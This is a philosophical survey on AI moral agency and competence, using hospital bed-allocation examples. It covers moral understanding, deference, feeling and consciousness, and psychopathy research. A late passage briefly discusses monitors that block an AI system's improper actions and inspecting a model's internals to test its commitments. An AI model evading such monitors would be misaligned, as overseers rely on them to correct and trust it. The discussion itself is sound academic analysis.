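Functionalists hold that what makes something a belief or a desire is the role it plays, not what it is made of. The officer's belief that Anna is in danger is a state that evidence of danger produces and that, together with her desire to save lives, leads her to give Anna the bed. If a state inside a machine played the same role, it would be a belief too. Someone would then have to check the second and third premises of the argument about weapons for each particular machine, because they would not be truths about machines in general.

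Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that moral agency depends on an agent's capacities, so an AI system could in principle be a moral agent. She imagines an alien called TJ who speaks English and gets on well with people, and asks whether we should change our minds about TJ's moral agency if its brain turned out to consist of gummy worms.

Yet Semler does not think existing systems qualify. She argues that they have no mental states, and that chatbots would have the wrong reasons even if they could act for reasons. Companies train chatbots partly by having people rank their answers, so the chatbot learns to give answers people like. If people had ranked sexist answers highly, the chatbot would give them. Semler concludes that it tracks human approval rather than what makes an answer right. She compares it to a man who holds back a sexist joke because the women in the room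 would stop talking to him. Like Kant's shopkeeper, he does the right thing out of self-interest.

This argument moves too quickly from how a chatbot learned to what it responds to now. A girl whose parents praised her for being kind might have become cruel if they had praised cruelty, but it doesn't follow that she is kind today for the sake of praise. To find out, we would have to see what she does when kindness is unpopular. Semler replies that children eventually learn to reflect critically on moral principles, and that systems trained this way do not seem able to. She wrote this in January 2025, and Lazar's more recent tests make it less convincing. But she is right that a chatbot can list excellent moral reasons for an answer even when those reasons didn't produce it.

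Semler also requires a moral agent to recognise moral reasons *as* moral reasons. If this means knowing that they are moral, both Huck and the chatbot fail. Her own explanation is more modest, requiring only that the agent see the reason as itself counting for or against an action. Huck meets that requirement, and so could a machine with no interest in morality as such.

### Credit and competence

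Moral worth belongs to particular actions, whereas competence belongs to the agent, so either can be present without the other. The callous officer may deserve full credit for what she does on the one night when a patient's suffering moves her. An excellent officer might give Anna the bed one evening only to impress a colleague, and she would deserve little credit for it but still be an excellent officer.

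Huck is another example. If Arpaly is right, his helping Jim has moral worth. But when he thought carefully about what to do, he decided to turn Jim in, and only what he took for weakness stopped him. In Lazar's terms, he has some practical competence but very little analytical competence, so he would be a poor source of moral advice.

Competence includes part of what gives actions moral worth. The sufficiency claim already requires that a competent officer be able to treat Anna's danger as a reason in itself, and she uses this ability whenever she acts as Arpaly and Markovits think she should. Acting rightly *because* it is right is better understood as a further achievement, since the paramedic who reaches for the morphine without thinking about morality is no less competent for that.

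A concern for rightness can still help an agent stay competent. Suppose the officer who thinks morality is a superstition has slowly begun to take patients in torn coats less seriously. Her existing concerns give her little reason to ask whether she is overlooking somebody. An officer who wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, does have a reason to ask. But the usefulness of this concern depends on the agent's beliefs about what is right, and in Huck's case it nearly led him to send Jim back to Miss Watson.

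## Moral understanding and reliance on another's judgement

An officer can care about her patients and still not understand her own decisions. This may be true of the officer who relies on a wise senior colleague for how much weight to give each consideration. If so, she lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why something is right or wrong that carries over to new cases.

### Hills's six abilities

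The philosopher Alison Hills set out an influential account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). On her view, understanding why a moral claim is true takes six abilities. Suppose that Anna should have the bed, and that the reason is that it would probably save her life but would help Ben only a little. An officer who understands this has the following abilities:

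1. She can follow somebody else's explanation. When a colleague goes through the two patients' chances, she sees why they favour Anna.
2. She can explain the choice in her own words, for example to Ben's family.
3. She can draw the conclusion from the reason. From the two patients' chances alone, she works out that Anna should have the bed.
4. She can draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case. The next night, the sicker of two patients will die with or without the bed, and the bed would save the other. She concludes that the other patient should have it.
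5. She can find the reason when she knows only the conclusion. If somebody tells her that Anna should have the bed, she points to what it would do for Anna, not to Anna's poverty.
6. She can do the same in the similar case. If somebody tells her that the less ill patient should have the next night's bed, she works out that the bed must be no use to the other one.

Hills thinks that understanding requires all six abilities, and she suspects that together they are enough. The officer with the borrowed weights may have the third, since she can apply the weights to Anna and Ben, but she could easily lack the fourth. If her colleague taught her to put danger first and never mentioned patients the bed can't help, she will give the next night's bed to someone it can't save.

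Hills also thinks understanding is different from knowledge. In her example, Mary has thought a lot about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If Mary is right and Eleanor believes her, Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor can't work out what follows for fish, or for animals that farmers treat better, so Hills says Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong.

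### Knowing right from wrong

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) replies that Eleanor just knows less than Mary. Mary knows about the crowded stalls, the separation of mothers from their young and the fear before slaughter, while Eleanor knows only that farming is cruel in some way. On Sliwa's view, understanding why something is wrong means knowing enough about why it is wrong, and how much is enough depends on the context. At a dinner party, someone might count as understanding why smoking causes lung cancer, but the same person might not at a conference of lung specialists.

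Hills describes a case that seems to show understanding without knowledge. A school receives a set of wildly inaccurate history books, and one pupil happens to get the only accurate copy. She reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know why, because she was too lucky in getting the accurate book. Sliwa answers that "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why he was evil" sounds like a contradiction. According to Sliwa, the pupil has the general capacity for moral understanding but hasn't achieved it in this instance. The capacity is what matters for questions about competence, and Hills and Sliwa can agree that the pupil has it.

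Hills and Sliwa disagree about what the capacity consists of. Hills thinks it is largely an ability to reason and explain, while Sliwa thinks it is the ability to know right from wrong, which people can learn through perception, emotion, imagination or experience as well as reasoning. In Burma, for example, George Orwell watched guards lead a prisoner to the gallows. When the man stepped aside to avoid a puddle, Orwell suddenly realised, without any argument, how wrong it was to kill him.

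Sliwa's best example is Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing in every situation. She acts as she does because it strikes her as right, which it does because she responds to the morally relevant features. But when someone asks her to explain, she shrugs and says it would be unkind not to help. Sliwa credits Julie with deep moral understanding. Sliwa also mentions philosophers who reason superbly about fairness but fail to notice the unfair treatment of women in front of them.

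Julie closely resembles the agent whom the sufficiency claim describes. If Sliwa is right, such an agent already has moral understanding, so critics can't demand it as an extra condition. If Hills is right, Julie lacks something, and the question is whether competence requires it.

The third and fourth abilities on Hills's list are abilities to reach a verdict from the facts. Julie has them in real cases, though she may do badly with abstract ones. The other four concern explanations. An officer who can't carry her judgement over to a slightly different case isn't reliable, so she already fails to meet the standard in the sufficiency claim. But she may still choose the right patient every time if all she lacks is the ability to explain her choices. She would be worse at training new officers, and Ben's family could fairly complain that nobody had told them why he had to wait. Explaining is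 therefore part of being competent in some roles, but it doesn't seem to be part of moral competence as such. It is also uncertain evidence of the third and fourth abilities, because people and language models can both give good explanations that had nothing to do with how they reached their verdicts.

### What is wrong with asking?

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes Sam, who sees a child drowning in a lake. Saving the child would ruin his expensive new suit, and he can't decide what to do, so he phones a reliable friend. The friend tells him to save the child, and he does. Most people find this disturbing, though they wouldn't mind if he had phoned to ask how deep the lake was.

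Moral deference means accepting a moral verdict simply because somebody else has given it. Philosophers who object to it don't object to children learning from their parents, or to adults asking for advice and then thinking it over. They disagree about what is wrong with deference in other cases. Hills thinks that people who defer lack understanding. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her contrast between a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", and someone who merely has access to one. Robert Howell and Andreas Mogensen, whose views Gudmunsen (2023) discusses in *Artificial Moral Agency*, object that borrowed moral beliefs don't express the believer's own character. Sarah McGrath points out that it is hard to identify anyone with better moral judgement than one's own.

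Sliwa thinks cases like Sam's make deference look worse than it is. In her example, Susan's friends have been playing pranks on a new girl in her class. Susan can't tell whether this is teasing or bullying, and she worries that loyalty is clouding her judgement, so she asks somebody she trusts. A doctor might ask a colleague to read a friend's X-ray for the same reason, or because the colleague has seen more X-rays. Sliwa thinks experience can also make people better at recognising unfairness or sexism. She thinks the troubling cases involve some other fault, such as moral ignorance, and Sam presumably disturbs us because he needed to ask.

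This defence is persuasive for occasional deference. If Anna turned out to be the officer's oldest friend, the officer would show good judgement by letting a colleague decide, and she would gain nothing by ignoring him. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, accepts Hills's claim that testimony gives only knowledge, but argues that this doesn't show we would understand more by disregarding testimony. Jones and Schroeter (2014) go further, arguing that people can adopt moral reasons from others and still relate to those reasons in the right way.

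Deferring about everything is harder to defend. Sliwa considers Sara, who has very poor moral judgement but always follows reliable advisers. On Sliwa's account, Sara might seem able to know right from wrong, although nobody would credit her with understanding. Sliwa replies that Sara needs moral competence of her own to tell good advisers from bad ones, because moral advisers, unlike doctors, aren't licensed. If she can't recognise kindness or sincerity, she found good advisers by luck, and this kind of luck doesn't give her knowledge.

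The same test works for the officer who borrowed her weights from a colleague. Suppose he grows callous and tells her to start counting patients' wealth. If she is uneasy about this, she has some moral competence of her own. If she adds wealth to her list without a second thought, her earlier decisions reflected his competence rather than hers.

### A machine that copies people

Gudmunsen imagines an agent that defers all the time and has no other way of making moral decisions. Its designers have collected an enormous database of moral decisions that people made in the past, with the facts of each situation. The "Moral Decision Machine" gathers the facts of its own situation, searches for a past one that is relevantly identical, and does exactly what the person did then. Gudmunsen uses it to answer philosophers such as Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who hold that machines can't respond to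 moral reasons. His argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. The moral reasons in a situation depend on its ordinary facts, so two situations that share all the relevant facts contain the same moral reasons.
2. People, on average, respond adequately to moral reasons.
3. The machine always finds a past situation that shares the relevant facts, and does what the person in it did.
4. So the machine responds adequately to moral reasons.
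5. The machine uses no code of moral principles, and has no emotions, consciousness or evolutionary history.
6. So an agent can respond adequately to moral reasons without any of these.

One objection is that the machine would be erratic. In a hostage crisis, it might copy a very cautious negotiator until the situation changed and then copy an aggressive one who would storm the building. Gudmunsen thinks this would look odd but not incompetent, because most negotiators respond to roughly the same reasons. The machine would also copy people's mistakes, but on average it would do no worse than they did.

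Another objection is that the judgement isn't the machine's own. Gudmunsen replies that people who use calculators still act for reasons, and that the database is as much a part of the machine as a brain is part of a person. A further worry is that no two situations are ever identical. He answers that only the relevant facts have to match, so for some purposes a driver on the phone is the same as any other distracted driver. If the world changed, he says, the machine would be like a time traveller, out of date in places but still adequate.

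The third premise is the weak one, because finding a relevantly identical case requires knowing which facts are relevant. When Anna says that somebody else should have the bed, the database might contain one patient who said this out of generosity and another who was afraid of the bill. To copy the right precedent, the machine has to recognise that the clerk's form matters. Gudmunsen accepts that somebody must decide what counts as relevant, and suggests adjusting the matching until most people agree that it captures every difference that matters. But then people are supplying the moral sensitivity. If McDowell is right that nobody can write down what matters, the designers can't write down a rule for matching cases either, though they could train the machine to match them using examples. Its success would then depend mainly on what it had learned about relevance, and the objection that such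 learning requires emotions would still need an answer.

Gudmunsen is also inconsistent about whether the machine understands anything. He grants that it might be unable to identify or understand the reasons for which it acts, but later credits it with moral understanding because it responds to reasons adequately. By Hills's standard, it would struggle most with the fourth ability. It could copy people's explanations and choices, but when a case differed slightly from every precedent, it couldn't work out what difference this made.

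Gudmunsen does conclude that the machine isn't a moral agent, but for another reason. It defers to the past person by treating their action as conclusive. This isn't foolish, since the machine is "morally blind" and needs directions as a blind person might. But if deference undermines autonomy, the machine isn't autonomous, so it can't be responsible for what it does. Gudmunsen suspects that this applies to many AI systems, including those that learn from a supervisor's feedback. The argument is weaker for feedback-trained systems, because a system that has finished training may no longer be consulting anyone. An agent can be competent without being responsible, so the problem with relevance counts more against the machine's competence than its deference does.

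### The moral Chinese Room

Semler separates responding to moral reasons from understanding them. She imagines someone who recognises moral reasons, gives each a weight and acts accordingly, perhaps by following a moral rulebook, without understanding any of this. She compares this person to the man in John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols.

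Semler says that the man in the moral version responds to reasons. That depends on whether he can read the patients' charts. If they reach him in symbols that mean nothing to him, he looks them up and passes out another symbol, and a nurse outside wheels Anna to the bed. He doesn't know that anyone is ill, so Anna's danger can't be his reason for anything. If he instead reads the charts in English and looks up how much weight to give to a danger of death, he knows the facts and is much closer to what Semler has in mind.

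Even he may not treat Anna's danger as a reason in itself. We could test this by slipping a page into the rulebook that gives points for expensive suits. If he counts the suits as readily as the danger, his reason for counting the danger was that the book listed it. If he balks, he had begun to see for himself what matters.

The agents in these examples go wrong in different places:

| Agent | Facts | Reasons | Explanation |
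|---|---|---|---|
| Eleanor | Knows few | Has one, on Mary's word | Can't extend it to fish |
| Officer with borrowed weights | Knows them | Weighs them on her colleague's word | Can't explain the weights |
| Julie | Notices them | Responds to them directly | Can't put much into words |
| Moral Decision Machine | Records them, but relies on others for what is relevant | Copies people who had reasons | Can only copy one |
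| Man who can't read the charts | Has none | Has none | Has none |
| Man who can read the charts | Knows them | Gives them the book's weights | Can't explain the weights |

A gap in the last column can lead to gaps in the others. The man who reads the charts will choose well as long as the rulebook covers every case. But he has nothing to go on when the rulebook's author didn't anticipate a patient's situation, whereas Julie would probably still see what to do.

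### Standing behind a judgement

Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that no machine could make a moral judgement, however good its verdicts. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. With intensive treatment, his father would probably live for another decade in poorer health. Without it, he would die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethics experts would give. He does what it recommends and sleeps easy that night.

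Sparrow thinks Adam is shallow and foolish, although nobody would say this of a man who used an app to work out his mortgage or who took a garage's advice about his engine. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he explains the difference roughly like this:

1. A moral decision belongs to a particular person, who can't hand over responsibility for it.
2. The force of moral advice depends on whether the adviser can stand behind it, which depends on her character and the life she has led.
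3. Machines don't have lives of this kind, or faces and bodies that could show whether they were sincere.
4. Nor can we make sense of a machine's feeling remorse, so no decision could belong to it as Adam's belongs to him.
5. So machines can neither give moral advice with authority nor make moral decisions of their own.

The story of Adam supports the first premise, but it shows little about machines. If Adam had phoned the panel directly, followed its advice and slept just as well, he would have been just as shallow. His mistake was to stop thinking about his father, and Sparrow agrees that no human adviser could have made the decision for him either.

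The second premise is true of some advice. As Sparrow says, the same thought can be profound when a wise person expresses it and banal on a tea towel. But an officer can often check advice. If she found an unsigned note suggesting that Anna was afraid of the bill, she could ask Anna, and it wouldn't matter who had written the note. When she can't check, an adviser's record gives her some reason to trust the advice, as it does with X-rays. People do remember whose advice they came to regret, even though Sparrow denies that anyone can calculate reliability in ethics.

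The remaining claim is that a decision can't belong to a machine. Semler imagines a being that works exactly like a person but has no experiences, and that has harmed somebody. It can give its reasons for acting, explain why the act was wrong and offer the victim compensation. This is much of what people want from someone who takes responsibility for a decision. Sparrow would presumably call this an imitation because the being feels no remorse, but then his argument depends on feeling rather than judgement.

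He is more convincing about who must answer for a machine's decisions now. He argues that the people who design or use it are responsible, and that when the stakes are high enough, this can be a strong reason not to use it. A program might choose between Anna and Ben better than most officers do, but the hospital would still need a person whom the family of the patient not chosen could hold to account.

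## Does moral competence need feeling or consciousness?

All the officers so far have had feelings, even the callous one. Suppose an exact physical copy of a good officer behaves just as the original does but has no experiences. She feels no pain when she stubs her toe and winces, and no pity when she comforts Anna. Philosophers of mind call such a creature a zombie. The zombie officer picks up the same facts as her human twin, gives them the same weight and makes the same choices. Anyone who denies that she is morally competent has to say either that she only appears to treat Anna's danger as a reason, or that treating it as a reason isn't enough for moral competence.

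### Véliz on moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, takes the first option. She thinks neither zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents, because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, an agent must have felt pain.
2. An agent that feels nothing can't value anything. At most, its "values" are items on a list, with numbers for their weight.
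3. An agent that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must understand harm and be able to act for moral reasons.
5. So an agent that feels nothing isn't a moral agent.

The first premise doesn't require experience of every kind of pain. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what some pains are like. The second and third premises rest on the view, which Véliz takes from David Hume, that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. When a person considers an act that would injure somebody, she remembers what pain is like and may flinch, and this helps to stop her.

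Véliz imagines a zombie standing on your foot. You ask it to move because it is hurting you, and it moves. She doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave if it has never felt pain.

We could check part of this by asking whether the zombie would have stayed on your foot if we had told it that your foot was numb. If so, its moving did depend on your pain. That doesn't prove that your pain was its reason for moving, but it isn't obvious that the missing element is a feeling. Some people have never been able to feel physical pain, and it would be odd to deny that they can step off someone's foot because it hurts that person. Véliz could correctly answer that these people have suffered in other ways. But her argument would then depend entirely on a general acquaintance with suffering, and she would need to explain how having felt grief, for example, helps someone understand the pain of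 a crushed toe.

Some of her other arguments apply to algorithms but not to zombies. She says people can only reprogram an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This was a fair description of chess programs and spam filters, but language models often change their answers when users argue with them. She also worries that algorithms follow stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, a program that avoids making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. That would be a failure of competence, but it has little to do with feeling, since a zombie doctor would vaccinate the child.

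### Semler's reply

Semler argues that moral agency requires four capacities, and that an agent could have each of them without consciousness.

The first capacity is action. On the standard view, people act when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do in the right way. Many of these states don't feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but she has no feeling of believing it. Somebody who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't feel any longing for it. Véliz could reply that both people have feelings at other times, and that these examples don't show that someone who never felt anything could have beliefs and desires. Semler traces the desire for the marker back to a desire to share knowledge, which she thinks needn't involve feeling either. She allows that some feeling of fulfilment might lie behind that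 desire, but doubts that it is part of what it means to want the marker.

The second capacity is having moral concepts. On this point Semler is mainly answering Raffaele Rodogno, who argued in 2016 that nobody can fully grasp the concept "morally wrong" without moral emotions such as guilt and indignation. Rodogno compares it with the concept "red". A blind woman who used a device to identify the light frequency of whatever she touched could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But she couldn't grasp why some colours calm people and others excite them, because that depends on how the colours look.

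Semler thinks this sets the bar too high. The blind woman surely has the concept "red", even if she is missing something. She can learn that blue calms people, and perhaps work out that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Similarly, an agent without guilt can learn what people feel guilty about and why. Rodogno could reply that the blind woman relies on sighted people for much of this, and that an agent without emotions would rely on people who have them. But depending on others to learn a concept doesn't prevent anyone from using it well afterwards. A zombie by definition uses the word "wrong" exactly as people do, so it would be strange to say that the zombie hasn't mastered it.

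Semler's reply is strongest on the third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons. She divides it into noticing what matters, recognising it as a reason, and being able to change one's decision accordingly. Véliz objects that an agent has to *feel* the pull of a reason. But people often do the right thing without feeling that pull, or against their feelings. At four in the morning, an exhausted officer may feel nothing as she reads Anna's chart, and still give Anna the bed because Anna would die without it. If we learned that an officer had made many good decisions in this state, we wouldn't conclude that she had been ignoring the reasons. Feelings can also make people act wrongly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration wouldn't affect them.

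Semler's reply about moral understanding is the weakest of the four. She observes that Hills describes the six abilities without mentioning feeling, and that people regularly understand the moral importance of experiences they have never had. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, yet many people understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. But the people in these examples have all suffered in some way, so the examples are consistent with Véliz's view that some experience of pain is enough. Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness.

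She then asks her opponents why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad, and how having felt some pains helps a person understand morality more broadly. One possible answer to both questions is that experience teaches people how much pain matters. An officer who has had a kidney stone, for example, may be less inclined to make a patient wait for morphine. But an agent that feels nothing could learn a good deal about this from what people will give up to avoid a pain. It would be at a disadvantage with a new kind of suffering that nobody had described, because it would have no experience of its own to extrapolate from. This suggests that experience is a useful source of moral knowledge, but not that competence requires it.

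Semler replies to Hume's point about motivation that an agent without feelings could still want other people to be well off. It might even have more desires like this than selfish ones, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying selfish desires. The question of whether these would be real desires raises the disagreement about action again, and someone who thinks that all desires ultimately depend on feeling won't accept that they are.

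### What the research on psychopathy found

Both sides also appeal to real people. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, dishonesty and a lack of guilt and empathy. Véliz argues that psychopaths show that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency, because they can report what other people consider wrong but have no moral convictions themselves. She accepts that they are sentient, but mentions evidence that more callous psychopaths tend to tolerate pain better.

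Much of the debate goes back to a 1995 study by James Blair, which used a task that psychologists had developed for children. Levy (2014) describes the task in *Psychopaths and blame*. Children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair would not be fine even if the teacher allowed it. The rule against talking is conventional because it depends on an authority, while the rule against pulling hair is moral because it doesn't.

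The psychopaths in Blair's small sample did not reliably distinguish moral wrongs, such as hurting people, from breaches of convention, which are wrong only if the authorities forbid them. One explanation is that people who lack empathy don't see another person's suffering as a reason that holds whatever the authorities say. But the psychopaths unexpectedly tended to say that *all* the acts were wrong whoever permitted them, so they gave the right answer about hurting people. They may have condemned everything just to make a good impression.

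In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to prevent this with a version of the task that forced participants to choose between the two kinds of wrong. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

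*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The studies used two other kinds of test. In one, people decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In the other, they rank reasons for and against an action, such as stealing a drug to save a dying wife. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounts for only about 2% of the differences between people's scores. The correlation was 0.16 for the sacrifice dilemmas and 0.10 for the ranking of reasons, and the second figure could easily be due to chance.

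Even these small numbers may be too high. The average correlation was 0.18 in published samples but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. Marshall and colleagues also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of unusual judgement. A utilitarian would call many of those answers correct, so they are poor evidence of moral incompetence.

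However, most of the participants were students and members of the public who scored higher or lower on psychopathic traits. Fewer than one in ten came from forensic or psychiatric samples. Sample type made no detectable difference to the results, but there were so few samples of each type that a real difference could have been missed.

Psychopathy was more clearly linked to what people say they care about. In a separate analysis of six studies with 4,294 participants, people with more psychopathic traits placed less importance on preventing harm (a correlation of −0.26) and on fairness (−0.17). Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found a similar gap among 102 students, whose psychopathic traits were related to what they said they would do in a dilemma but not to what they judged acceptable.

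People with psychopathic traits seem to differ from others in how they judge right and wrong, as well as in how much they care about it. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found across three studies that these traits affected people's judgements about frightening others but hardly affected their judgements about injuring them. They suspect that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without any feeling for the victim. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an online study that asked some people whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their grasp of society's.

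### Autism and two kinds of empathy

Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that moral agency doesn't require empathy, because autistic people lack empathy but can deliberate and make moral judgements. If she is right, something other than a lack of empathy must explain psychopaths' moral failings.

Semler describes a reply by Elisa Aaltola, who distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what somebody else is thinking or feeling, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. According to the research Aaltola relies on, psychopaths tend to be good at cognitive empathy and poor at affective empathy, while autistic people tend to be the other way round. Aaltola concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy, which requires consciousness.

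These are broad generalisations about two very varied groups. If they are roughly correct, they undermine Kennett's argument, because autistic people have the kind of empathy that she thought they managed without. But they don't establish Aaltola's conclusion, because psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. Semler adds that psychopaths have problems with rational self-control, which could explain their behaviour just as well as a lack of shared feeling does. Since everyone in these studies is conscious, the studies can't show what an agent with no experiences could do.

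### Good judgement without concern

Suppose an officer with strong psychopathic traits writes excellent answers to test cases, but on the ward he gives beds to patients whose families might be useful to him. Whether his case supports the view that moral competence needs feeling depends on what competence is.

The definitions give different results for him, as they did for the officer who judged the case flawlessly and then gave in to the shouting. Someone who judges him by his written verdicts, as Haas and colleagues' definition allows, can cite him as proof that competence doesn't require concern for others, while someone who follows Lazar can cite him as evidence that the practical half of competence does require it. The same facts therefore seem to support opposite conclusions, although nobody disagrees about what he knows or does.

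The sufficiency claim requires an agent to treat Anna's danger as a reason and to act on it, so he isn't a counterexample. He fails at one of these steps, and the research doesn't establish which. He may have learned only that examiners see her danger as a reason, without seeing it as one himself, or he may see it as one and be unmoved. Critics can still say that in human beings, feeling is what turns a fact about somebody else into a reason to help. The evidence on psychopathy fits that view reasonably well. But that evidence is about how people come to care, and something other than feeling might turn such facts into reasons to help in a different kind of agent.

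### Punishment and dissuasion

Another argument starts from accountability. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) point out that public bodies control their officials through rewards and penalties. These bodies can hold someone to account only if the prospect of a penalty can dissuade her. In people, that deterrent effect depends partly on the capacity to suffer. An official doesn't want to go to prison or lose her rank, and nobody can switch off that aversion.

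Operators can design an AI system to avoid penalties too, but they can remove that aversion just as easily, or delete the memories behind it. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that only human beings should count as moral agents in a bureaucracy, but they don't base this on consciousness, which they think the debate has overemphasised. Véliz does connect moral agency to consciousness. She says locking up a robot would be "mere staging", because losing freedom can't punish a being that doesn't value it. Like Sparrow, she thinks the people behind a machine should answer for what it does.

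But an agent that nobody can usefully punish may still be competent. A hospital can no longer discipline an officer on her last shift before retirement, but that doesn't make her a worse judge of who needs the bed.

The ease of editing a machine does matter for competence in another way, because an operator who can delete a system's aversion to penalties can presumably also delete its concern for patients. A hospital that used such a system would have to recheck it after every update, however well it had performed before.

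### A sense of justice without sentience

Something must keep an agent to its principles if feelings and penalties do not. The political philosopher John Rawls held that citizens need a sense of justice, by which he meant the ability to understand and apply principles of justice, and normally to be moved to act because of them, not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system could in principle have this ability without sentience.

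Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think understanding and applying principles are clearly cognitive tasks. Acting from principles is harder to account for because it seems to require a sincere inner commitment. Rawls included acting from principles to exclude citizens who follow fair rules only while the rules suit them, and who would abandon them once they had enough power. The two authors read Rawls as objecting to such citizens because their good behaviour is fragile, not because it lacks sincerity. On this reading, a system that followed the principles in all the circumstances it might face would meet Rawls's requirement.

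Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest testing for a sense of justice by placing a system in the majority in some votes and the minority in others, to see whether it respects the same principles when they work against it. Nobody can rerun a person's life like this, and people can't be certain even of their own motives. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe that current systems have a sense of justice, and they doubt that one will emerge unless somebody deliberately designs for it.

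Their account makes acting from a principle depend heavily on robustness, which isn't always enough. In the world where profit always leads to right action, Arpaly's shopkeeper is robustly honest for the wrong reason. They mention, among other mechanisms, a monitor that blocks a system's improper actions before it carries them out. This looks like the supervisor who secretly corrects the visit counts for an officer who doesn't respond to need. They could answer that the monitor is part of the system, so the commitment belongs to the whole. They also suggest looking inside a model to find out whether the principles are producing its choices. That would be better evidence than consistent behaviour, since it might distinguish the shopkeeper from someone who cares about honesty.

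Researchers can look for something like emotion in the same way. In 2026 they reported functional emotion concepts in a language model, meaning internal states that represent emotions and influence what the model does. This makes it harder to say that a machine's values could only be a list with numbers attached. But it doesn't show that the model feels anything, because a philosophical zombie would have every functional state that a person has and still feel nothing. It also doesn't show that the model cares about anyone, since a con man may represent his victim's fear accurately and use it against her.

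### Which roles an unfeeling agent should fill

Even if an agent without experiences could be fully competent, people might have good reasons not to give it every job. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, imagines machines that reason well about morality and act from moral reasons, but feel nothing. One could object that such a machine could replace a human decision-maker anywhere. A hospital has no reason to prefer one of two equally good human doctors, so preferring a human to an equally good machine may seem like mere prejudice.

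Semler thinks some decisions call for more than moral agency. On her view, human beings are moral patients as well as moral agents, but the machines she discusses are not moral patients. Human beings also feel emotions, whereas she thinks these machines have at most functional or behavioural equivalents. She argues that these differences matter in some cases that involve relationships or certain forms of responsibility.

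Suppose Ben dies on the ordinary ward after Anna gets the bed. His family may want to hear the news from someone who can feel sorry and who knows what it is to lose a person. A machine that made the right choice for the right reasons could explain that choice perfectly and still not be what they needed. This is a reason to have a human talk to the family, but it doesn't obviously count against letting the machine choose between the patients.

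## Deciding well when unsure what morality requires

The sufficiency claim requires a competent agent to weigh the reasons she has noticed. It leaves open what the officer should do if she is unsure how heavily to weigh her promise to Ben's family against the danger to Anna.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about morality

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) adapts a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which the doubt is only about facts. Susan, a doctor, thinks her patient is equally likely to have condition A or condition C. Drug A would cure him completely if he has condition A but kill him if he has C, and drug C would do the reverse. Drug B would almost completely cure him either way. Suppose he has condition C. In one sense Susan ought to give him drug C, because it would cure him. But she can't know that, and a 50% risk of killing him would be reckless. A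 sensible doctor would give drug B, although she is certain that one of the other drugs is better.

In a second case, Susan knows all the facts. A woman and a chimpanzee are both dying, and Susan has one vial of a drug. The woman would survive with a welfare of 50 if she got all of it, and the chimpanzee with a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the drug, each will survive with a welfare of 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human being's. If it counts for nothing, she should give the woman everything, which scores 50 against 49 for splitting. If it counts fully, she should give the chimpanzee everything, which scores 100 against 98 for splitting. Splitting the drug is therefore slightly wrong on both views, but either of the other choices might be a grave mistake.

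A blood test could settle Susan's doubt in the first case but not in the second. People can't always tell which kind of doubt they have. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat any animal that is a person but doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She may be unsure what chickens can experience or which experiences make something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding what to have for dinner. MacAskill and colleagues take this as a reason to treat both kinds of doubt the same way.

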